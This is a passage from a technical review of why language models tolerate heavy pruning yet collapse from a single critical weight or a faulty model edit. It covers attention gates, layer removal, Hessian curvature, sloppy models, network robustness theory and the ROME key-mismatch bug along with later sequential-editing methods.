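Other experiments also found that gates reduce the largest activations, but by different amounts. In small pilot models, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that a gate cut the largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2. It also cites an earlier experiment in which a gate cut it from 1,053 to 125. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) suggests that corrections from many later tokens add up at the sink token during backpropagation, which promotes the growth of massive activations, and that a gate weakens those corrections. The measurements on Pythia-410M and a Qwen model with about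 a billion parameters fit this explanation.

Forbidding large activations during training works badly. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, trained models with 2 billion parameters and clipped any activation above a limit. Training failed with a limit of 100 or less. With a limit of 1,000, it finished but was unstable, and the final loss was slightly higher. They conclude that the model uses outliers (unusually large values) to control how much normalization shrinks the other values.

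This is mostly compatible with the view of Sun and colleagues that massive activations are an artifact of the design, because a model can need rescaling without needing massive activations to do it. When Qiu and colleagues added gates to both attention and normalization, the largest activation fell from about 6,000 to 430 and the final loss improved slightly, from 1.964 to 1.951. The normalization gates added 3.7 million parameters, about 0.2% of the total, and made the model about 5% slower.

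The two papers do disagree about the effect of replacing normalization with a function that squashes each number separately. Sun and colleagues found that this limited the largest activation to 153 without raising perplexity. Qiu and colleagues could train such a model only at a much lower learning rate, and its perplexity was nearly 30% higher than the standard model's. The difference could come from the training settings, so this remedy looks less dependable than gates.

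Some released models already include changes of this kind. Qwen3-Next has gated attention. Qiu and colleagues found that its largest activation was only 38.5, compared with more than 1,000 in Qwen3-235B, which lacks the gate. OpenAI's GPT-OSS gives each head a learned sink, so that no real token has to serve as one, and it has no massive activations either. But both models still have what the researchers call residual sinks, positions in the stream that are unusually large for nearly every token. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 also has a learned sink, but its first token can still attract substantial attention.

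### The missing test

A brief search found no published experiment that tests whether these redesigned models still collapse when a single weight is removed. Smaller massive activations make a collapse less likely, because a large activation is one of the two things that make a weight critical. But in Llama-7B, restoring the massive activation recovered less than half of the lost accuracy and reversed only about a tenth of the rise in loss. A model that never had massive activations might therefore still depend heavily on a few weights for other reasons.

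Some remedies could also move the weakness elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues multiplied each position in the stream by a learned weight just before normalization, which cut the largest activation in their small model from 2,800 to 640. In a larger model, one of the new weights grew to 7.19, while most stay near 1. The larger model still used a large number to shrink everything else, but it now produced that number by multiplying a moderate activation by a stored weight. Zeroing that weight might do as much damage as zeroing a critical weight in Llama-7B. A learned sink raises the same concern because it is also a stored number that a head relies on.

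A gate that responds to the input seems more promising, because it removes much of the need for massive activations. To test this, researchers could train two models on the same data, one with gates and one without, and look for critical weights in both. They could not rely on activation spikes alone to find these weights, since the gated model would have few spikes, so they would also need to remove weights or neurons in groups and measure the damage. If the gated model kept working after the removals that ruin the other one, this weakness would be a consequence of a design choice. If it failed too, massive activations would be only one way for a model to become dependent on a single weight.

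## How can a model survive heavy damage and fail from a tiny change?

Llama-2-70B can lose 32 of its 80 layers, about 27 billion weights, and, after a little retraining, still answer multiple-choice questions nearly as well as before. Llama-7B stops working when it loses one particular weight. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers who removed the layers looked for the ones that changed the vectors passing through them least, while the critical weight produces one of the largest numbers in the model.

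### Removing layers

Lad and colleagues deleted one layer at a time from GPT-2 and Pythia models and compared the predictions with the undamaged model's on a million tokens of text. Their figure of 72–95% evidently excludes the first layer, whose deletion was catastrophic. In Pythia, swapping the last two layers was about as bad. In the middle of the models, swapping two neighbouring layers did less damage than deleting one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* also reports that deleting any layer except the first barely raised perplexity. The first layer probably finishes turning tokens into vectors, so without it every later layer receives vectors unlike those it received in training.

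Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections cause the robustness, because they let a model build its prediction from many short paths through the layers, none of which is essential. GPT-2 tolerated more damage than Pythia. This may be because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which switches off parts of the model at random, but its layers are also smaller, so each deletion removed less.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues removed whole blocks of layers. To choose a block of a given length, they measured the angle between the vectors entering and leaving each candidate and picked the one with the smallest angle, usually deep in the model. They then repaired some of the damage with a little fine-tuning. Accuracy on MMLU, a four-choice test of knowledge, stayed almost flat until the share of layers removed reached a threshold,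 then dropped to the level of guessing.

| Models | Share of layers removed when accuracy collapses |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen family | 20% |

Deleting these layers is an enormous change by count but close to the smallest available by activation change.

Accuracy drops so suddenly partly because of how the test is scored. In the repaired models, the loss rose slowly and smoothly, even at the thresholds where accuracy collapsed. An answer counts as wrong as soon as another option scores higher than the correct one, so a gradual decline can look like a sudden failure.

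Multiple-choice tests also make the damage look milder than it is. Gromov and colleagues found that removing any layers hurt performance on GSM8K, school maths problems that the model has to solve in writing. Newer models have the same weakness. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers written by the undamaged versions. Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tests that require writing. Retraining all the remaining weights on maths problems raised Llama's GSM8K score from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before the damage. Qwen-2.5-7B's score rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% originally.

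In some places, removing a single layer sharply cut maths and coding scores but barely affected summaries of news articles. This result and Lad and colleagues' can both be true despite their apparent conflict, because a small error rate per token can add up. If damage changes 5% of the tokens, the chance that a 100-token solution comes out unchanged is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Many of those changes would be harmless, but one wrong digit can spoil a solution.

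Accumulated errors are only part of the explanation. Shrestha and colleagues also asked for the first token of the answer to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, which leaves no time for errors to accumulate. Removing some of Llama's middle layers still made the model much worse at these sums. The model therefore needs those layers for the arithmetic itself, though this does not prove that the arithmetic happens there.

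More retraining may not be enough to restore a damaged model. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned a published version of Llama-3.1 that had lost half its layers and then been trained on about 94 billion more tokens. It still reached only 49% of the original model's GSM8K score. They treat this result as suggestive because the model differs from their own in several ways. A model with half as many layers might also do worse at maths even if it had been built that size.

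### Removing weights and neurons

Engineers also shrink models by deleting individual weights, usually the smallest ones. *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models* (Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that roughly 30–50% of the weights in several language and image models could be deleted without a significant loss in performance. The researchers chose which weights to delete without any retraining, but in most tests they then fine-tuned the remaining weights on the task before measuring the damage. Only Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from Llama-7B, had no further training. Removing a large share of its weights also did little harm to its MMLU score, so deleting the smallest weights presumably spared the critical one.

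Deleting the 40% of weights closest to zero is a smaller change than it sounds. If the weights follow a bell curve around zero, that 40% contributes less than 4% of the sum of the squared weights.

Results are more mixed for newer models built for one kind of task. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) removed neurons from the feedforward layers of Qwen2.5 maths and coding models. They started with the neurons that were least active on the model's own task compared with ordinary questions and conversation. The scores are percentages of problems solved, with no retraining.

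| Neurons removed | Maths, 7B | Maths, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
| 5% | 93.3 | 82.5 | 81.7 | 47.6 |
| 10% | 92.2 | 82.1 | 79.3 | 45.1 |
| 20% | 85.7 | 68.9 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| 35% | 57.9 | 22.4 | 43.3 | 6.7 |

Siam and colleagues describe a robustness threshold at 15–20%, but the small coding model lost a quarter of its score at 5%. Accuracy also doesn't measure all of the damage. With 30% of its neurons gone, the larger maths model still solved 69% of the problems, but 99.7% of its outputs got stuck in a loop or failed to stop, often after giving the right answer.

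When Siam and colleagues instead removed the neurons most specific to the task, taking out about 10% was enough to cause complete collapse. Removing the same number of the least task-specific neurons had lowered the larger maths model's score by two points.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a stricter comparison. Deleting the weights most involved in harmful answers sharply reduced such answers. Deleting random weights, matched in number and size, changed neither the harmful answers nor the models' general abilities, so the effect depended on which weights were deleted.

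Rounding follows a similar pattern, although it changes nearly every weight. Gromov and colleagues did their repairs on models rounded to 4 bits per weight, which leaves only 16 possible values for each. But some numbers need more precision. *HessFormer* (2025) describes a method for models above about 6 billion parameters that keeps a few unusually large dimensions at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 8.

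### The curvature argument

There is a mathematical reason to expect a model to tolerate most small changes and be very sensitive to a few. Let d be the list of changes to all the weights. If d is small, the loss changes by about

ΔL ≈ gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd

Here g contains the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. At a minimum of the loss, every slope is zero, so only the second term remains. H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, with a row and a column for every weight. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j changes.

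Any such matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the weights' effects separate. Each direction is a particular combination of changes to the weights. Measured along these directions, the formula for a minimum becomes

ΔL ≈ ½ (λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + … + λₙcₙ²)

where cᵢ is how far the change goes in direction i and λᵢ, the eigenvalue, is the curvature in that direction.

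Suppose a model has a million weights, and its loss has a curvature of 10,000 in one direction and 0.01 in all the others. For a random change of length 1, the square of the component in each direction is about one millionth on average. The steep direction then adds an average of ½ × 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.005 to the loss, and the other 999,999 directions together add about another 0.005, for a total of about 0.01. A change of the same length made entirely along the steep direction raises the loss by ½ × 10,000 = 5,000, or about 500,000 times as much.

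A loss of 5,000 is unrealistic, since a model that guesses evenly among 100,000 tokens has a loss of only 11.5. The formula would become inaccurate long before that. But the ratio between the worst direction and a random one is the same for smaller changes. A change of length 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.000001 in a random direction and by 0.5 in the worst one. A rise of 0.5 increases perplexity by 65%.

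On this account, a single weight can be critical only if a steep direction lies mostly along that weight. If the direction instead involves all million weights equally, changing any one of them by 1 moves the model only 0.001 along it and raises the loss by about 0.01, no more than a random change does. Raising the loss by 5,000 would require changing every weight by 0.001 with exactly the right pattern of signs. With random signs, changes of the same size would again raise the loss by about 0.01.

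This also helps explain why rounding is often cheap, since the errors have no particular reason to line up with the steep directions.

Real models meet the assumptions only approximately. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) estimated the curvatures of the loss for OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters on Wikipedia text. Some were large and negative, so the loss curves downward in those directions and the model was not at a minimum for that text. Granziol and Juarev call the result only indicative, partly because they don't know what the model was trained on. Away from a minimum, the loss can also slope. A random change is about as likely to go up the slope as down it, so the slope's effect averages out, but a change can be chosen to go up it.

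Granziol and Juarev also found that curvature links the layers, so changing one layer alters the slopes in others. In a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, they tried to predict how a layer's slopes respond to a random change while ignoring the changes in every other layer. The average error was 94% as large as the response itself. Each of the other 27 layers may contribute only moderately, but their combined effect is large. Engineers therefore cannot reliably predict the harm from changing several layers by adding up the harm from changing each one alone.

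The formula fails badly for large changes because the curvature changes as the weights do. The seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B are an example, since scaling their outputs is equivalent to scaling the weights that feed them. When Qin and colleagues halved the outputs, perplexity rose from 5.54 to 6.09, a rise in loss of 0.095. Setting the outputs to zero is twice as large a change, so the formula predicts four times the rise in loss, or 0.38, and a perplexity of 8.1, but the measured perplexity was 3.85 million.

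Deleting a critical weight is a large change of the same kind, so measuring the curvature of the undamaged model would not have revealed the collapse.

### Sloppy models

Physicists and biologists had found the same unevenness in much smaller models. They call a model sloppy if it is very sensitive to a few combinations of its parameters and hardly affected by the rest. The sensitive combinations are called stiff, and the others sloppy or soft. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) suggests, as a rough test, that the smallest eigenvalue should be no more than about a thousandth of the largest.

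*Optimization and variability can coexist* (Bauer, Bialek and colleagues, 2025) describes a small circuit of neurons that controls a crab's feeding rhythm. A model of the circuit has twenty parameters, which set the number of each kind of ion channel. The eigenvalues, which measure how sensitive the rhythm is to changes in different combinations of these parameters, span a factor of about 10 billion. Because the effect on the rhythm grows with the square of the change, some combinations can vary 100,000 times as much as others for the same effect.

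They also studied ResNet20, an image-recognition network with about 270,000 weights that learned to sort pictures into ten classes. It had about ten stiff directions, one for each class, and a long tail of softer ones with no obvious lower limit. When they shuffled the labels, the network could still learn them perfectly, but it had more directions of moderate and high curvature. What a network learns evidently affects how many directions of change can damage it.

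The pattern may not carry over to language models, which choose among about 100,000 tokens rather than ten classes. If it does, a model could have around 100,000 stiff directions, still a tiny fraction of its several billion directions.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that images, text and sound are very uneven in this sense, and cites work linking this to the unevenness of the network. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) disputes that imbalance in the data is the main reason why a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2019) shows that very wide networks with random weights are already sharp in a few directions and almost flat in the others.

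This is one of the better candidates for a general property of large networks, since it appears even before training. But it is weak evidence of fragility, because a stiff direction is dangerous only if likely changes point along it, and almost no random change does.

### Random failures and targeted attacks

The best-known general account of such systems comes from the study of networks. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two simulated networks of 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, most nodes had about the same number of links. The other was scale-free, meaning that most nodes had only a few links while a few hubs had very many. The researchers removed nodes and measured the average number of steps on the shortest path between the remaining nodes.

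Removing 5% of the scale-free network's nodes at random didn't change this distance, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. In the even network, the choice of nodes hardly mattered. Nearly all nodes in a scale-free network have few links, so a random failure usually hits one of those, while an attacker can target the hubs. A map of the Internet from the time behaved the same way. Removing 2.5% of its nodes at random had no effect, but removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled the distance.

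This resembles what happens when people delete random weights and critical ones, but the theory does not apply directly to language models. In a feedforward layer, every neuron reads from and writes to every position in the residual stream, so all neurons have the same number of links and none is a hub by that measure. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* also notes that the theory covers whether nodes stay connected and leaves out what the network does over time. Llama-7B fails without its critical weight even though its neurons all remain connected.

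*Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test on language models. It treated two neurons as linked if their activations rose and fell together, which does allow for hubs. In Qwen2.5 models, disabling a random 1% of neurons lowered MMLU accuracy by less than 1%, while disabling the 1% that were the strongest hubs lowered it by at least 20%. But disabling the 1% with the largest activations also lowered accuracy by at least 20%, so the hubs might matter because of their large activations rather than their links.

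Even ordinary networks need not have vulnerable hubs. In *Onion-like networks are both robust and resilient*, Hayashi and Uchiyama (2018) describe networks whose well-connected nodes link mainly to each other and form many loops. These networks stay connected much better under attack. Qin and colleagues similarly recommend spreading a language model's critical functions over more neurons.

That protection may reduce performance. Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues found in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (2020) that in networks with linear dynamics, robustness to changes in the weights trades off against performance. Language models are not linear, so the trade-off may not apply to them.

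### Highly optimized tolerance

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle explain the same mixture of robustness and fragility without relying on hubs. A system optimized against the shocks that usually hit it survives them very well but becomes very sensitive to other shocks.

Their example is a forest on a square grid. A spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits, and the aim is to have as many trees as possible left afterwards. If trees grow at random on more than about 59% of a large grid, most of them form one connected mass, and a single spark can destroy it. A planner can plant much more densely by leaving firebreaks, with the most breaks where sparks are most likely. On a grid of 32 by 32, this saved more than 90% of the possible trees on average. But a single tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through, and if sparks land elsewhere, they hit the large unbroken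 stands that the planner had considered safe.

In a made-up example of this trade-off, a forester has 11 units of firebreak to divide between two equal forests, and a fire burns 1/r of a forest that has r units. Sparks hit the northern forest 99% of the time. The best division is about 10 units for the north and 1 for the south, and the average fire then burns 0.99 × 1/10 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.109 of a forest. Dividing the units evenly would raise this to 0.182. If sparks later become equally common in both forests, the average fire burns 0.55 of a forest under the optimized plan, three times as much as under the even one.

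The theory partly fits trained models. Training optimizes a model for the kinds of text in its training data, usually with every weight in place, so it puts little pressure on the model to tolerate losing one. By the same reasoning, models should be hypersensitive to losing a middle layer, but most are not. Residual connections probably provide that tolerance as a side effect.

*A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms* (Nayak, Salim and colleagues, 2008) tested the theory on three mathematical models of how cells divide. A brief search found no such test on trained AI models. One could train two copies of a model, randomly damaging the weights of one during training, and then expose both to that kind of damage and to other kinds. The theory predicts that the copy trained with damage would tolerate the familiar kind better but perform somewhat worse, and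 might still fail under the other kinds. The comparison between GPT-2 and Pythia hints at the better tolerance of familiar damage, but GPT-2's smaller layers could also explain it.

### Genes that yeast can lose

Yeast is a useful comparison because geneticists have deleted nearly all of its roughly 6,000 genes, one at a time. In a rich growth medium, the cells survive about four in five of these deletions, and the remaining thousand or so genes are essential. Some of the tolerance comes from backups, since yeast can lose either gene in some pairs but not both, as with the neurons P and Q.

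A gene that yeast can do without in standard laboratory conditions may still matter in others. When researchers grew the deletion strains in hundreds of other conditions, such as with different drugs or nutrients, about 97% of the deletions affected growth in at least one. Similarly, removing some of a model's layers can leave its MMLU score intact but harm its arithmetic.

Yeast can also survive without some essential genes if it has a suitable mutation elsewhere in its genome. In one screen of 728 essential genes, this was true of 124. The repair of OLMo-1B worked in much the same way, by adjusting other weights to make up for the missing one.

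We can't tell which genes a biological system can lose from the fact that it is sloppy. Bauer and colleagues point out that the gene network that lays out a fruit fly's body is sloppy, yet deleting one of its genes harms the result even if all the other parameters readjust. A soft direction usually combines small changes in many parameters, while a deletion sets one component to zero.

Llama-7B has one known critical weight in seven billion, while one in every five or six yeast genes is essential. That makes the model look far sturdier than yeast, but a gene does much more than a weight, so a neuron or a layer would be a fairer comparison. Yeast has a thousand essential genes, but biologists do not call it fragile, since a cell rarely loses one.

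## Why do small edits to stored facts sometimes wreck a model?

Engineers often want to change one thing about a model and keep everything else, for example when a country elects a new president and retraining would cost too much. In early 2024, two research groups found that a leading method for doing this could ruin a language model by changing a single fact. The main cause was a mistake in the code, though one group had called the problem a fundamental limitation of the method and the other had called it a butterfly effect.

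### How ROME changes one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, a method for changing a model's stored facts. Meng and colleagues first used a procedure they called causal tracing to look for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts "Seattle". They added random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually makes the answer wrong. Then they reran the noisy version with one internal vector restored to its normal value and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

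Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery seemed to come from the feedforward parts of the middle layers.

ROME therefore treats the down projection W of one such layer as a lookup table. The input is a key k, which identifies the subject, and the output Wk carries what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches for an output v that makes the model answer "Paris", then changes W so that the key produces v:

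new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here v − Wk is the difference between the wanted output and the current one. C summarises the keys that the layer receives on a sample of Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ turns the change away from directions that other keys use heavily. The denominator scales the change so that multiplying the new W by k gives exactly v. The change has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of the same list of numbers.

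Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and we ignore C. The output for the key (2, 1) is 3 but should be 8, so it needs to rise by 5. The denominator is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, so ROME adds 5 × (2, 1)/5 = (2, 1) to the weights. This raises the output for the key to 8. The output for a key at right angles to it, such as (1, −2), doesn't change.

Editing one fact can change millions of weights. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, W has about 67 million entries, and the formula can alter all of them, though it normally alters each one very slightly.

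### Disabling edits

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, January 2024) used ROME to make up to 1,000 edits in a row to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. Each edit inserted a false statement from the CounterFact collection, so the model could not already know it. At first almost every edit worked, but somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th, the model suddenly forgot the earlier edits, failed at ordinary language tasks and could no longer be edited.

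The last edit could ruin the model without any earlier damage. When Gupta and colleagues made it first, on a fresh copy, it ruined that copy too. They called such changes disabling edits. On average, these moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. They found no disabling edits with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers, and concluded that the problem was "a fundamental limitation of ROME".

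A month later, in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested each of CounterFact's 21,919 facts on a fresh copy of the model. ROME edits ruined GPT-J in 85 cases, GPT-2 XL in 77 and Llama-2-7B in 21, or at most 0.4% of the edits to any one model. The worst edit raised GPT-J's perplexity from 50 to 184,391 and cut its accuracy at finishing passages from 61% to zero.

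Yang and colleagues compared the weights of a ruined Llama-2-7B with those of a healthy edited copy and found that the ruined model's weights had changed far more. This is evidence that the cause was not tiny, as the paper's title suggests. They also noticed that the facts whose edits ruined GPT-J and GPT-2 XL mostly had one common word as their subject, at the very start of the prompt, as in "Twitter was acquired by Elon Musk".

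### Two versions of the same vector

In March, Gupta returned to the problem with two colleagues. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reports that they found nothing in ROME's mathematics to explain why some updates were so large. They then read the code and found that it did not match the formula.

The mismatch concerned the key. A subject's vector depends on the words before it, so ROME is meant to put various short random openings in front of the prompt and average the resulting keys. Call this average k, and call the key from the plain prompt k₀. The formula uses k throughout, but the code used k₀ in two places:

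change = (v − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k₀)

The intended denominator, kᵀC⁻¹k, is positive for any nonzero k. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the sampled keys. If u = C⁻¹k, then k = Cu, and the denominator equals uᵀKKᵀu, which is the squared length of Kᵀu and is zero only if k is zero. The mixed denominator, kᵀC⁻¹k₀, measures how closely two different vectors align, so it can be positive, negative or very close to zero.

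If k in the earlier example is still (2, 1) but k₀ is (−1, 2.1), the mixed denominator is −2 + 2.1 = 0.1 instead of 5. To raise the output for k₀ by 5, the code adds 5 × (2, 1)/0.1 = (100, 50) to the weights, which is 50 times the intended change. The output for k₀ rises by exactly 5, so the edit passes a test with the plain prompt. But the output for k rises by 250, and the output for an unrelated key such as (1, 0) rises by 100.

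In 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, the faulty code made the new fact more likely than the old one 99.9% of the time, which probably helped to hide the mistake.

*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the other group, reports finding the same mismatch independently. In GPT-J, the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that ruined the model and 12.78 for normal edits. The numerators were much closer, at 140 and 89, so the small denominator accounts for nearly all of the difference.

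The follow-up also explains why so few facts were dangerous. For most subjects, k and k₀ are similar. But a one-word subject at the start of a plain prompt is the first token, and models give first tokens unusual vectors, as the work on massive activations also found. When a random opening precedes the subject, the subject is no longer first and its key looks normal. Llama-2-7B avoids this because it adds a special token to the start of every text. When Yang and colleagues removed that token, the model collapsed too. The 21 facts that are dangerous in Llama-2-7B involve names that end in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr.", and why they are dangerous remains unexplained.

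Using k everywhere prevents the collapse. Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 edits to GPT-J in a row with both versions of the code:

| Code | New fact preferred | New fact preferred when reworded | Neighbouring facts intact | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| Corrected | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |

Each of the first three scores is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so random guessing would score 50. The overall score is their harmonic mean. After 5,000 edits with the original code, GPT-J did only a little better than chance.

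With this correction, the edits that used to wreck the model usually don't take effect. When Yang and colleagues used the average key throughout, only 31% of those edits took effect in GPT-J and 5% in GPT-2 XL, compared with more than 90% normally. The edits fail because the new fact is stored under the average key, but the plain prompt produces a different key. Putting random text before the prompt raised both figures to 100%.

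A disabling edit was therefore a large change. It targeted one fact and one layer, but it changed the layer's weights hundreds of times as much as a normal edit. A model's failure after such a change is poor evidence that it is sensitive to small ones. The model's unusual treatment of the first token did contribute to the failure, but it was harmless until the code mixed the two keys.

### Decline over thousands of edits

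Models still got worse gradually with the corrected code. When Gupta and colleagues made each edit on a fresh GPT-J, neighbouring facts scored 80.6, but after 5,000 edits in a row they scored 59.5. MEMIT also collapsed after about 1,400 successive edits to GPT-J. The edit that triggered the collapse was harmless on a fresh model, so the damage had accumulated over the earlier edits.

In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) found two likely causes. One is that editing methods make the model too confident in the edited facts. An unedited Llama-3-8B gives the right answer to a CounterFact question an average probability of about 49%, while edited facts got 75–99%, depending on the method.

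The other cause is that the edited matrices keep growing. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, they were more than ten times their original size. The five edited layers then accounted for 85% of the total size of what all layers write to the residual stream. Because the model rescales the stream before reading it, the contributions from all the other layers shrink, much as they do next to a massive activation.

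An editing method called ENCORE stops optimising each edit once the new answer is the model's most likely one, and penalises distance from the original weights. It made 10,000 successive edits without noticeably lowering the model's scores on a set of multiple-choice and classification tests. AlphaEdit, the best earlier method of this type, had managed about 3,000.

Those tests do not show all the damage. The edited Llama-3-8B scored 60 on neighbouring facts and 524 on a measure of how varied its writing is. The unedited model scored about 89 and 635 in *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025). The two studies may differ in their set-ups, but the gaps are large. Jiang and colleagues' method almost preserved both scores, though over only 2,000 edits. It calculates every new target from the original weights, so errors in earlier edits do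 not carry over into later targets.

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) traces the damage to the few directions in which a weight matrix has its strongest effect. General abilities depend heavily on these directions, and repeated edits distort them. Filtering out the parts of each update that interfere with those directions preserved the abilities much better.

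Some of the longest runs use lifelong normalization. Before each update, the editor works out how the layer's output should move to make the new answer more likely. Different edits partly ask for the same movement, and over thousands of edits that shared part can add up. The editor therefore keeps a running mean m and spread σ of these movements over all edits so far, and replaces each new one, z, with

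(z − m)/σ

Subtracting the mean removes the shared part, and dividing by the spread evens out the scale. A separate penalty discourages large updates. If 200 updates of length 1 all point the same way, they move the weights a distance of 200, compared with √200, or about 14, if they are all at right angles to each other.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, proved that this combination keeps the expected size of each update bounded and makes unrelated updates nearly perpendicular. The proof assumes that the statistics settle fast enough. Nobody can check this directly, but measurable substitutes behaved as expected. The total change can still grow, because even perpendicular updates slowly add up.

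Ma and colleagues' editor works well in practice. Early edits made later ones more successful, because they improved the running statistics. After about 17,000 updates from Wikipedia, Llama-3-8B scored 81% on the new facts with this editor, 63% with AlphaEdit and nearly zero with MEMIT. In a run of 500,000 edits, the editor scored 72%, compared with 25% for the unedited model. But the published tests of general ability stop at 30,000 edits and use only classification tasks, which can miss damage to the model's writing.

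In one of the paper's experiments, removing normalization lowers the editor's score on new facts in Mistral-7B from 78.90% to 39.13%. The unedited model scores 39.14%, so without normalization the editor evidently does almost nothing. The experiment shows that this editor needs normalization to make edits at all, but it is weaker evidence that normalization protects the model.

Ordinary fine-tuning's reputation for editing facts badly also came largely from how people had implemented it. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found that earlier studies trained a model on one fact until it had memorised it, then trained it on the next, which overwrote the first. Normal training cycles through all the examples repeatedly. Switching to that order raised the success rate on 1,000 facts from 75.3% to 99.7% in Llama-3-8B, and from 41.1% to 100% in Mistral-7B.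 Averaging each update over a batch of facts then reduced the harm to other abilities.

With a well-chosen layer, their method handled 100,000 edits without harming general abilities, and it also worked on a model with 72 billion parameters. It partly avoids the problem of successive edits because the model trains again on the whole list of facts each time one is added. This repeated training is practical because even a long list of facts is tiny compared with the original training data.

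Within two years, the number of edits a model could withstand rose from hundreds or a few thousand to at least tens of thousands. Some slow decline remains, but the earlier limit came mostly from the editing methods rather than the models.

### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested ROME's reasonable assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then tried ROME at nine layers. Many facts appeared to sit outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but editing those layers still worked.

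The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results for each fact raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing linked more strongly to that layer (a correlation of −0.13).

These figures are less decisive than they look because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left very little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with reworded prompts, neighbouring facts and a second model. They also tried three other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

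A possible reason is that each layer adds its output to a shared residual stream. Suppose layers 5 to 10 together add 6 to the score for "Seattle". An edit to layer 15 that adds 10 to the score for "Paris" would make "Paris" score higher without changing those earlier layers. Hase and colleagues propose that edits override stored facts in roughly this way, from layers before or after the ones that hold them. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact, so the result counts more against using tracing to choose where to edit than against their account of how facts are stored.

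Later work supports Hase and colleagues. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned 160 places in Llama-3-8B, one at a time, and repeated this with two other models. Fine-tuning nearly any one of these places taught the model the new facts almost perfectly. Edits to early layers carried over best to reworded questions, but edits to later layers usually did less harm to general abilities. The best compromise was in layer 22 of Llama-3-8B, layer 23 of Mistral-7B and layer 6 of Qwen2.5-7B.

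They found these places by trying them. *HiEdit* (2026) also learns which layers to change, through reinforcement learning, and picks different layers for different facts. In its examples, both early and recent edits still hold after 20,000 edits. The right place to edit may therefore depend on the fact after all, but this does not show that causal tracing would find it.

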